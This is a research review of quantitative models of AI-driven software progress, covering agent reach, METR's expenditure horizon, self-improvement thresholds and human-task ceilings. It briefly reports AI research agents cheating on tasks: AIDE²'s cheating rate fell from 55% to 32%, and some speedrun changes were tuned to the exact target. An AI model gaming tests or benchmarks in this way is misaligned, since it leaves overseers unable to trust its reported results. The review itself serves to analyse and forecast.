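x_A = (1/a) · ln[ q(a − h) / ((1 − q)h) ] = (1/10) · ln 13.5 ≈ 0.26

At that point, 44% of the improvements remain. Doubling the spending on agents to 0.52 would reduce that to 40%, while spending the same extra money on people would reduce it to 34%.

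People working alone would have had to spend 0.81 units to get down to 44%. Agents therefore do 0.81 units' worth of human work for 0.26 units. They do this however much work people have already done, because human search removes the same proportion of easy and hard improvements. But if the developer runs the same agents on the same program again, they find very little.

Reach matters much more than speed, as the table shows for a few other cases.

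| Reach | Agents' speed relative to people | Spending on agents before it pays to stop | Improvements remaining at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 times | 0.26 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 100 times | 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 10 times | 0.36 | 22% |
| 0.08 | 10 times | 0 | 100% |

Agents that are ten times faster still can't find 40% of the improvements, while agents that can find 80% instead of 60% miss half as many as before. In the last row, agents search ten times as fast as people but can find only 8% of the improvements. They aren't worth funding, because even the first dollar spent on them yields only 0.8 times as many improvements as a dollar spent on people.

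Agents may have had a reach close to 8% in the spring of 2026. Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's work on a frontier program at about a week of professional labour in one place and around a month in another. If one person would need a year to find 63% of a program's possible improvements, a month of work corresponds to a reach of 8%. With that reach, agents would be worth using on their own only if they searched more than 12 times as fast as people for the same money.

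### Falling returns within one activity

Cunningham and Shetty also convert the model into the terms of the growth equation. They define the level of software as

A = [ln(1 / improvements remaining)]^(1/β)

When only people work, the logarithm equals h · x_H, so doubling human effort always multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 2 if β is 1. The exponent for human effort is therefore 1/β, which matches the growth equation with λ = 1.

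Agents with a reach of 0.6 do worse with every doubling:

| Spending on agents | Improvements remaining | A (with β = 1) | Exponent for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 71% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 0.13 | 56% | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | 44% | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.52 | 40% | 0.91 | 0.01 |

Doubling agent effort from the stopping point raises A by about 12%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.16. A different β would change the exponents for people and agents by the same factor. If β were 0.5, the exponents would be 2 for people and 0.33 for agents.

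This fall happens within a single activity as agents exhaust what they can find there, so it is not a composition effect, but it can add to one. In the earlier three-activity example, faster growth in kernel work lowered the aggregate exponent from 1.14 to 0.96. If agents did all the kernel work and had already reached their stopping point, the exponent for kernels would drop from 0.6 to about 0.1, and the aggregate to 0.58. A developer could avoid most of this loss by moving the money back to people.

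The growth equation can't represent such a fall because it describes software with a single number, A. If people optimize one copy of a program and agents optimize another until each has 44% of its improvements left to find, A is the same for both copies. But 44% of the easy improvements remain in the copy that people optimized, and only 7% in the copy that agents optimized. The next dollar spent on agents would find about six times as much in the first copy as in the second.

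For the same reason, an agent's test results depend on the program it is given to improve. An agent may match a week of human work on a program that only people have worked on, but barely improve one that other agents have already tried to improve. Two agents may therefore achieve less than two people, even if one agent achieves as much as one person.

Most forecasting models don't limit agents to the easier improvements. In some, AI makes human researchers faster, and in others it replaces them with an ever larger automated workforce. Either way, better AI permanently raises the pace of progress. But in the apple-picking model, a new generation of agents produces a jump in the level of software, after which each dollar spent on people yields the same fraction of the remaining improvements as before.

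### Which activities have more within reach?

Cunningham and Shetty sketch how easy and hard improvements might be distributed across areas of AI research. In their sketch, most improvements to pre-training are beyond what agents can find, because tests are slow and expensive and progress may therefore depend on careful human thought. They expect agents to do better at prompting and scaffolding, where ideas are cheap to test.

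The sketch is conjecture. Cunningham and Shetty call it "very heuristic" and base it on no measurements. They also leave out the total number of improvements in each activity, because they expect developers to have allocated human effort so that its returns are about equal across activities. The ratio of easy to hard improvements is then what matters for agents.

One result in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits the sketch for scaffolding. The paper describes AIDE², a research agent that rewrites its own code. It proposes a change to itself, tests the new version on a set of AI research tasks, and keeps the changes that do best on hidden evaluations. In eight days without human help, it found seven successive improvements, including a new way to search and better handling of its growing memory. The rate of cheating on a separate family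 of tasks also fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for a human-engineered agent.

The experiment shows that agents can find some improvements in scaffolding, but not how many they missed. For pre-training, the evidence since April points against the sketch. OpenAI's staff credited Codex with helping to generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Such help should have been rare if agents couldn't find most pre-training ideas. However, Codex was working with people, while the sketch is about agents working alone.

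### Measured curves for people and agents

If the model is right, agents should lead at small budgets and people at large ones. Early tests found this pattern. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, agents were ahead after two hours and people were ahead after 32. People also overtook agents with more time on PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing AI papers. The agents in both tests are long out of date, so the results support the general pattern but don't show when people would overtake agents today.

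In July 2026 METR defined the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a program by the same amount. Below that budget the agent would improve the program more, and above it the person would.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, using its earlier estimate that people need about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain. Six models started from a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000, including the model and the chips for its experiments. Because training times vary by chance, METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

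None of the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held up in the repeats, so both models had horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best with a speedup of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. Each matched one or two typical human records.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best models' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code, which it found by measuring where each training step lost time. Most of the other changes adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants. The maintainer rejected several changes that depended on the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached it.

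The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work, and METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher price. The brackets show the agent's speedup at the crossing point, which is each horizon divided by the price.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3%) | $2,300 (0.9%) |
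| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4%) | $9,400 (0.9%) |

GPT-5.5's speedup was about 0.9% after $2,300 of spending and about the same after $9,400. The apple-picking model predicts this plateau once an agent has found everything it can. The $14,400 figure for Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence because it is more than METR spent on any run.

The expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which agents and people have found equally much, and it can be more than is worth spending on agents. In the worked example with a reach of 0.6, the horizon is 0.92 units, but funding agents stops being worthwhile after 0.26. METR suggests also measuring the saving at this earlier point, which is how much more people would have cost than agents for the same result. In the example, the saving is 0.55 units.

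Some features of the test put the agents at a disadvantage. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs, and METR thinks better scaffolding would waste far fewer of them but doubts this would raise the largest speedup the agents reached. The March record also included at least one improvement from an AI system, so some of the easy improvements had already been made. METR first tried a record from 2024 but set those results aside because the models remembered later human records and applied them.

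The speedrun had large improvements left to find. The table of word continuations that made training six times faster in the autumn could presumably have been found in March, but none of the six models found an improvement that large.

### Newer models on the same kind of problem

The July test was soon out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) points out that the test omitted Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. All three took part in Prime Intellect's contest, in which agents improve the optimizer of a small language model. The table shows what share of the gap to the human record each of four models closed. The one-day figures are calculated from the contest's scores.

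| Model | Gap closed after one day | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

The models ran with different scaffolding and for different lengths of time, so small differences in their results mean little. But the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is far too large for the differences in setup to matter. The contest also starts well behind the human record, so a model that remembers published records could score higher than it would on a new problem.

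Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap on the first day and another 41% over the following week or so. Its progress slowed to about five percentage points a day but didn't stop, which doesn't fit a hard limit on which improvements agents can find. The results make sense if agents can find harder improvements but take longer to do so. Returns to agent effort would then still fall, though more gradually than in the model, and the best time to switch back to people would be later.

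If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the two curves will not cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

### How the limit could move

Cunningham and Shetty present the limit as temporary, because each generation of agents can find harder improvements than the last. Evidence of what agents can't do therefore goes out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating tests of agents' limits on every new model, because almost every result it reviews describes a model that has since been replaced. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

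The limit can move quickly, as it has in mathematics. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of the open problems left by Paul Erdős and that about six hundred remained. Tao thought the next big advance in models might solve a few more. By August, METR's review of discoveries listed mathematics among the fields that had visibly sped up.

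Higher reach alone doesn't guarantee steady progress. Suppose that successive generations reach 60%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the improvements in a program, and that each finds everything it can. Every generation after the first halves the number of improvements left. Each halving is worth 0.69 units of human work, whether reach rises by 20 percentage points or by 5. With β at 1, each of these generations adds the same amount to A, so A grows by a smaller percentage each time.

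These jumps may be hard to see in overall progress. Developers release models often and update scaffolding constantly, so many small jumps could look like a smooth trend.

Another objection is that the set of improvements isn't fixed. Discoveries by people can create new easy improvements, such as writing the kernels that a new architecture needs. In November 2024, a speedrun contributor connected early layers of the network to later ones, a pattern from 2015 computer vision research, and cut training time by 8%. Later records built on the change.

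If every two improvements that people find open up one easy improvement for agents, and agents find it promptly, each unit of human work produces 1.5 times as much progress as it would without agents. This gain lasts for as long as people keep making discoveries, because agents depend on those discoveries for new improvements to find.

Agents also speed up the people they work with, which the apple-picking model leaves out. METR studied this in a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

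In the model, this kind of help raises h, the rate at which people find improvements. If h rises from 1 to 1.8, two units of human spending have the same effect as 3.6 units would have had before. The extra 1.6 units are about twice what agents contribute by working alone in the worked example. The benefit grows as people do more work, while the contribution of agents working alone is limited. But the 1.8 comes from a comparison of two AI models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. The task also gave fast, clear feedback, and help on slower research may be worth less.

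Even a large speed-up of this kind needn't change the returns exponent r. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the work left for people when an agent's existing knowledge covers only some of the decisions in a project. If people have to make 20 of every 100 decisions, a project twice as large takes twice as much human work. A better agent might leave them only 10 of every 100, but doubling the project would still double their work. In the growth equation, such an agent multiplies research effort by a constant, which speeds up progress without changing r.

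### When agents can keep improving themselves

In the first model, agents work on a program that has no effect on their own abilities. When agents work on AI itself, the improvements they find can enable the next generation of agents to find harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty add this feedback in a second model, which they describe as only a proof of concept.

The model ranks improvements by height on a scale where people can reach 100. Each generation of agents finds every improvement within its reach, and the next generation's reach depends on the total that people and agents have found. Until that total passes a minimum, there are no useful agents and people make all the progress.

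Progress sustains itself without further human work if

b · d > 1

Here b is the number of points of height that the next generation gains when agents find another 1% of all improvements. The density d is the percentage of improvements that lie within one point of height, just above what agents can already reach. (Cunningham and Shetty write b as β, although it is not the β of the growth equation.)

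Suppose that b is 1.5 and a new generation is 4 points higher than the last. If d is 1, it finds another 4% of all improvements, which raises the next generation by 6 points. The generations after that gain 9 and 13.5 points. If d is 0.5, the same 4-point rise yields only 2% of the improvements. The next two gains are 3 and 2.25 points, and the gains shrink fast enough that their total, including the original 4 points, never exceeds 16.

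The condition depends on the improvements just out of reach, so a field with many improvements left can still stall if few of them are only slightly harder than the ones agents can already find. Agents may also reach a range of difficulty with many improvements, accelerate for a few generations and then slow down again. Cunningham and Shetty state the same condition in terms of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the time horizon improves agents' research enough to more than double the time horizon of the next generation.

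Human work makes the condition harder to meet because agents gain nothing from finding improvements that people have already found. The published formula omits this effect. If people have found half of the improvements just above the agents' height, the model's equations imply an effective density of half of d. With b at 1.5 and d at 1, progress would then fade instead of accelerating. People have found no improvements above a height of 100, so the effective density there is d. Self-improvement could therefore stall a little below the human level but accelerate above it, if human work or more computing power carried agents past that level.

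Nobody has measured b or d for any kind of AI research. In Prime Intellect's results, Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, which suggests that many improvements were only slightly too hard for Opus 4.8 to find. But people had already found improvements that closed the whole gap, so the contest can't show how many undiscovered improvements are similarly hard to find. A better test would let one generation of agents work on a program until they found no more improvements, then give the improved program to the next generation. METR designed its test to avoid starting from programs that agents had already worked on, because that earlier work makes a new agent's horizon look shorter.

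## Can slow or hard-to-automate research hold back the rest?

The earlier example with three activities used a weighted average with fixed weights, so doubling the efficiency of every kernel always added 0.3 doublings to overall efficiency, however far the other activities lagged behind. But one kind of progress often can't replace another. If a model spends half its computing time on one process and half on a second, speeding up only one can't make the model more than twice as fast.

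Cunningham and colleagues represent this case with two processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. Each process is now weighted by its share of the remaining cost, so a slow process gains weight as the other gets cheaper.

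Suppose a fast process and a slow process each initially account for half the cost, and research effort on each doubles once a year. Research has an exponent of 1.5 on the fast process and 0.6 on the slow one.

| Years | Weight of the slow process | Aggregate exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.72 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.64 |
| Long run | nearly 100% | 0.60 |

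The aggregate exponent falls from the average of the two activity exponents to the lower one only because their weights change. This isn't a composition effect, since effort stays evenly divided between the activities throughout.

If AI doubles the growth of effort on the fast process, overall efficiency at first grows by 1.8 doublings a year instead of 1.05, but its growth still ends up at 0.6. Automation brings the gains from the fast process forward, but the resulting lead in efficiency eventually disappears, because that process would have become a negligible part of the cost without AI too.

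Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", and it can include a period of acceleration. Suppose that AI researchers can improve only one of two processes, that nobody improves the other, that the number of AI researchers grows with overall efficiency, and that λ is 1 and β is 0.4. By itself, research on the improving process has an exponent of 2.5, above the threshold of 1. But the condition given by Cunningham and colleagues implies that overall progress speeds up only while that process makes up more than (1 + β)/(1 + λ) = 70% of the cost. If that share starts at 90%, acceleration ends once overall efficiency has tripled. Efficiency can still rise toward ten times its original level, but more and more slowly.

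How strongly research activities depend on one another is an empirical question. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites estimates of the elasticity of substitution for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median of about 0.5. These estimates come from differences in the people who work on a project, so they are indirect evidence about combining people with AI. Jones also points out that in a minute, a computer can invert a matrix that would take a person a lifetime, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much.

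### Two returns instead of one

In the standard growth equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Radford.

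Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that can only partly replace one another. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α. Progress then feeds back into research in two ways. It widens the share of tasks that AI can do, which Tadepalli calls capability, and it raises the amount of work that each chip does on those tasks, which is efficiency. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

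share of tasks that need people: 1 − α = A^(−μ)

AI work per unit of computing power: ν = c · A^η

When A rises by 1%, the share that needs people shrinks by μ% and the work per chip rises by η%. The letter c is a constant. With the number of people and chips fixed, each channel has its own returns:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β

capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

effective exponent: r* = the smaller of r_E and r_C

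Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The efficiency returns are the usual returns exponent, applied to the cost of running AI. They are the number of times the supply of AI work doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. The lower σ is, the less this limit rises when AI takes over another task.

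Progress accelerates without outside help only if the returns for both efficiency and capability are above 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI work becomes abundant, but research is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more tasks, but the AI workforce grows too slowly and is spread across more of them. Unlike in a weighted average, a high return for one can't make up for a low return for the other.

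The minimum describes where growth eventually settles. Before then, both channels matter, and progress can speed up for a while even if r* is below 1.

### How large are the two returns?

Tadepalli estimates each return from growth rates. All rates here are continuous, so 0.69 a year means one doubling a year.

For efficiency, the calculation divides growth in AI work per chip (0.92 a year) by growth in the staff of leading AI companies (0.86 a year), which gives r_E = 1.07.

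The capability calculation starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. Converting a longer horizon into a larger share of automated work requires knowing how much research consists of long tasks. In METR's task set, the hours of work in tasks above a given length fall off in a way that implies an index k of 1.31, meaning that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. With σ at 0.61, a value taken from GATE,

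r_C = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45,

using unrounded inputs. Each doubling of cumulative effort would cut the share of work that needs people by a factor of about 2.5.

The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence:

- In 49% of draws both returns were above 1, so progress accelerated without outside help.
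- In 37% only the capability returns were high enough.
- In 7% only the efficiency returns were high enough.
- In the remaining 7% neither was.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from historical data. The median of r* was 0.99, with an interval of 0.44 to 2.21. The finding that efficiency is the weaker channel is better supported, since efficiency was lower in 80% of draws.

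The speed of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from combinations of inputs. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open-weight models on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware (1.17 a year). The other half is split equally among estimates for language model training (0.99), computer vision (0.92), and only the training gains that don't depend on scale (0.09). The table uses Tadepalli's formulas and input ranges to show how a few other choices would change the results.

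| Assumption | r_E | r_C | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's central values | 1.07 | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| Efficiency growth from running costs alone | 1.36 | 3.45 | 1.36 |
| Geometric average of the four efficiency estimates, same weights | 0.83 | 3.45 | 0.83 |
| Computing power for experiments counted as research effort | 0.80 | 2.58 | 0.80 |
| More of research consists of long tasks (k = 0.52) | 1.07 | 1.37 | 1.07 |
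| Tasks cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0) | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| Both of the last two changes | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Choosing a different kind of average is enough to move the effective exponent below 1, but the capability returns fall below 1 only when several inputs are unfavourable at once.

However, the capability estimate may be too high for slow research. METR's tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context, which makes them closer to fast-feedback research than to choosing an architecture. The value of k also rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and the longest took people 18.5 hours. The calculation assumes AI fails at tasks because they are long. If AI fails because nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good, a longer time horizon may automate much less of the remaining work.

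The model also excludes full automation, since some share of tasks always needs people. If AI becomes better than the best researchers at choosing what to study, the model includes this only as an efficiency gain on that task, although some forecasts expect that kind of judgement to drive an explosion.

### How high is the ceiling?

Even with unlimited AI work, the tasks that need people limit research capacity, the total amount of useful research that people and AI can do together. Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling is

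ceiling = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is what the human researchers could do alone. With σ at 0.61, the power is 1/0.39 ≈ 2.56. If half the tasks need people, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6 times L. If a tenth do, it is 10^2.56, or about 370 times L.

The ceiling is the most AI could add, but a real workforce may fall far short of it. The table gives research capacity as a multiple of what people could do alone.

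| AI work relative to human work | Half the tasks need people | A tenth of the tasks need people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 210 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 |

When half the tasks need people, having ten times as many AI researchers as human ones already achieves most of the possible gain. After that, automating more tasks matters much more than adding AI researchers. When only a tenth of the tasks need people, even a thousand times as many AI researchers as human ones leaves capacity well below the ceiling, so making AI work cheaper remains valuable for longer. This is why Tadepalli finds efficiency the more likely constraint, even though the tasks are complements.

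The results depend heavily on σ, and Tadepalli says no direct estimate of it exists. The two ceilings fall to 4 and 100 if σ is 0.5, and to 2 and 10 if tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0). If σ is 0.83, the top of the range, they are about 60 and 760,000.

AI software could keep improving after research capacity reached a ceiling. If human-only tasks stayed at a tenth forever, capacity would eventually stop growing and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find. But 370 times today's research capacity could still produce a great deal of progress first. With λ at 0.5, it would raise the initial pace of progress about 19-fold.

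### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they need to test their ideas. If experiments and thinking are strong complements, a large AI workforce could spend most of its time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experimental computing power is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as usual. If the elasticity is exactly 1, labour's share of λ alone has to exceed β. If it is below 1, experiments eventually cap research input, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of people would also make accelerating progress, which they consider fairly implausible.

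The elasticity estimate is based on what companies did as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If the two inputs can easily replace each other, a company should buy much more computing power per employee. If it needs them in fixed proportions, that ratio should hardly change. The data consist of 27 yearly observations in total from four companies.

In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is 2.58, which means that a doubling of wages relative to the price of computing power goes with about six times as much computing power per employee. This suggests that researchers can make up for scarce computing power with better experiments.

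Their alternative model counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. When the largest training run becomes ten times bigger, the same research budget allows a tenth as many experiments of that size. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the largest run in the same proportion. This model gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

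The results are opposite because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive.

Neither result is secure. The baseline estimate falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when the price of computing power is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, while the baseline estimate is above it. The alternative model gives values near or below zero in every check, but its data are weaker. No company published how much computing power it used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used one third as much for research as for training in every year. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

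That assumption almost determines the alternative result. The regression controls for training computing power, and research computing power is always a third of it, so only the number of employees is left to vary. The estimate therefore can't show how companies adjusted their experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed much.

The two models may fit different activities. The baseline model describes kernel writing and scaffolding reasonably well, since engineers can test a change there without a new training run. The alternative model is a better fit for architecture and pre-training research, where some benefits appear only at scale, as with the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. A shortage of computing power for experiments would therefore slow architecture and pre-training research most, which matters because they have produced some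 of the largest past gains.

### Better at research, but not at everything else

Cunningham and colleagues consider another way progress could be lopsided, in which AI improves quickly at the skills AI research needs but more slowly at other work. They call the skills that help find better algorithms narrow capabilities, and those that raise economic output broad capabilities.

Whether software progress accelerates depends only on AI's narrow capabilities, such as finding better algorithms. If better algorithms make AI better at finding more of them, this feedback loop can continue even if AI remains poor at managing a project or running a business. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization tasks, while broad capabilities may need data that is slow to collect.

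Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to them. Suppose that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of algorithmic progress by 1.2%, enough for efficiency to accelerate. If the same 1% rise also weakens the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the relevant sum is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so broad capabilities keep improving but at a falling rate. In this situation, a returns exponent based on algorithmic efficiency could be well above 1 and still be of little use for judging effects on the economy.

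The distinction also matters inside AI research if some activities need broad capabilities. Agents could improve kernels and settings ever faster without developing the judgement to find a new way for models to learn. Progress would then run into the limit from adding costs. The activities that agents can improve would become cheap, and the others would determine the pace. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this combination but have not yet modelled it.

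They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but describe how a narrow one could spread. A system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while in use. Such a method would help with many other tasks.

### Moving people and computing power

If one activity falls behind, a laboratory can give it more people and chips. This is a good objection to any forecast that assumes a fixed research mix, but moving resources does not remove the limit that the slow activity places on overall progress.

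Tadepalli's ceilings already assume that researchers are reallocated in the best possible way. When AI takes over half the tasks, every researcher moves to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. This doubles the ceiling from about 3 to 6. When only a tenth of the tasks need people, moving everyone to them raises the ceiling tenfold, from about 37 to 370.

The full size of these gains depends on people being equally good at every task. A laboratory whose kernel engineers can't do architecture research would gain less, at least until it retrained them or hired others.

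Jones reaches a similar conclusion for money. In this model, a laboratory with a fixed budget spends less on tasks that machines have made cheap and more on the rest. If machines initially take a third of the budget and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited machine intelligence makes research only 2.25 times as fast. If machines also take over a quarter of the tasks that people do, the limit rises to 4 times. If they take over 90% of those tasks, it rises to 225 times, so automating the remaining human tasks helps far more than reallocating money, though reallocation also helps.

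A company can also get more computing power for research by using chips that now serve customers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, ten of whom mentioned this choice between research and customers. One suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do the work of $1 million in research salaries. But ten also mentioned the financial pressure to release products, because AI companies need revenue and investors. A company that already uses half its chips for research can at most double that amount this way, and only if it stops serving customers.

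Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the views of five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. This increases thinking work 900-fold, while computing power for experiments grows as usual. Most of the researchers said the main bottleneck would be the time experiments take. They expected overall progress to become roughly 2 to 20 times faster.

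If the pace of progress is proportional to thinking work raised to some power, these answers imply an exponent of only 0.10 to 0.44. Each doubling of the workforce would then speed up progress by 7% to 36%.

The researchers disagreed about how much each reply would help.

| Researcher | Gain from allocating people and chips better | Gain from running smaller experiments wherever possible |
|---|---|---|
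| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | About 1.5 to 2 times, the same as removing all bugs | More than removing all bugs |
| 3 | 10 to 100 times, very uncertain | 10 times |
| 4 | Little | Massive |
| 5 | 5% | 15% to 20% |

The allocation figures cover a whole project, while the figures for smaller experiments cover only its experimental part. The median answer for allocation is a 20% gain. The sceptics thought companies already used their chips efficiently, especially for large experiments. The most optimistic researcher expected AI workers to avoid the poor communication and conflicting interests that slow human organizations.

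Five people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research. The interviewers also recruited them through their own professional networks. The scenario assumed that computing power kept growing, so the researchers might have given lower figures for a fixed stock of chips.

### Making slow research quick

The other reply is that slow research could become faster. If researchers can predict the result of a large experiment from a small one, they can test new architectures more quickly, which makes architecture research more like kernel writing.

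The interviews give this reply more support. Three of the five researchers expected at least a considerable gain from smaller experiments. These experiments are already common, and writing the code often takes longer than running them, so cheap AI coding would allow many more. But some methods work only in large models. One researcher doubted that reinforcement learning from human feedback would have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

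Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their alternative model. The number of useful experiments is

experiments = x · (research computing power / training computing power),

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If research gets a third as much computing power as training and only full-size tests are informative, the company can afford a third of an experiment. If tests at a thousandth of the full size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the company can run about 333.

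This huge improvement happens only once. If x then stays at 1,000, the number of experiments is fixed again and the condition for an explosion is unchanged. For progress to keep accelerating when experiments are the bottleneck, better AI has to keep improving extrapolation. For example, if x grows in proportion to A^ξ, then under the growth equation λξ must be larger than β. This means the returns to extrapolation, λξ/β, would have to exceed 1, just as Tadepalli's two returns do.

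Nobody has measured ξ. It can't stay high forever, because a small enough test contains no information about large models. But laboratories may be far from that point, and a single jump in x could remove the bottleneck for long enough to matter. Extrapolation could also improve without smaller tests, if researchers learn to recognize from theory or past results which gains will grow with scale.

### Work that has to happen in order

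Both replies assume that a lagging activity can absorb more resources. Trammell gives two reasons why it may not, beyond the general limit on useful research effort.

Experiments have steps that must follow one another. A training run updates the model's weights many thousands of times, and each update depends on the one before. With more chips, researchers can do more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips.

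Suppose testing an architecture takes four rounds, each with two weeks of thinking and coding and two weeks of training. The test takes 16 weeks. AI researchers who think and code almost instantly would cut this to eight weeks. If the first three rounds can also use small models that train in a day, the test takes 17 days. Testing a hundred architectures at once might find a better one, but each test would still take 17 days, and together they would need a hundred times as many chips.

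Small-scale tests therefore use less computing power and shorten the sequence, while moving more agents to the activity does neither. The laboratory still spends two weeks on the last full-size round, unless it trusts its small tests enough to skip it.

The other reason is the need for coordination. One of Forethought's interviewees noted that adding engineers to a project can slow it down, because they have to review each other's code. AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, but they may also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

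That weakness would matter most in slow research. A hundred agents who share a mistaken idea about a kernel find out within minutes, but if the mistake is about an architecture, they may use up a month of the laboratory's experiments first. Trammell expects developers to make AI researchers more varied over time through fine-tuning and continued learning after training, but this also takes research.

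## Do recent data show the returns changing?

AI progress can speed up without any change in the returns to research. Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic efficiency used to double once a year and now doubles twice a year. Its research effort may be growing twice as fast, with no change in the returns exponent. Larger training runs may account for the extra gains. The laboratory may have shifted its research mix towards activities that contribute more, or research within each activity may have become more productive. Economists call it an identification problem when several causes could produce the same observation. Researchers could use detailed records to distinguish the causes.

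| Cause of faster progress | What detailed records would show |
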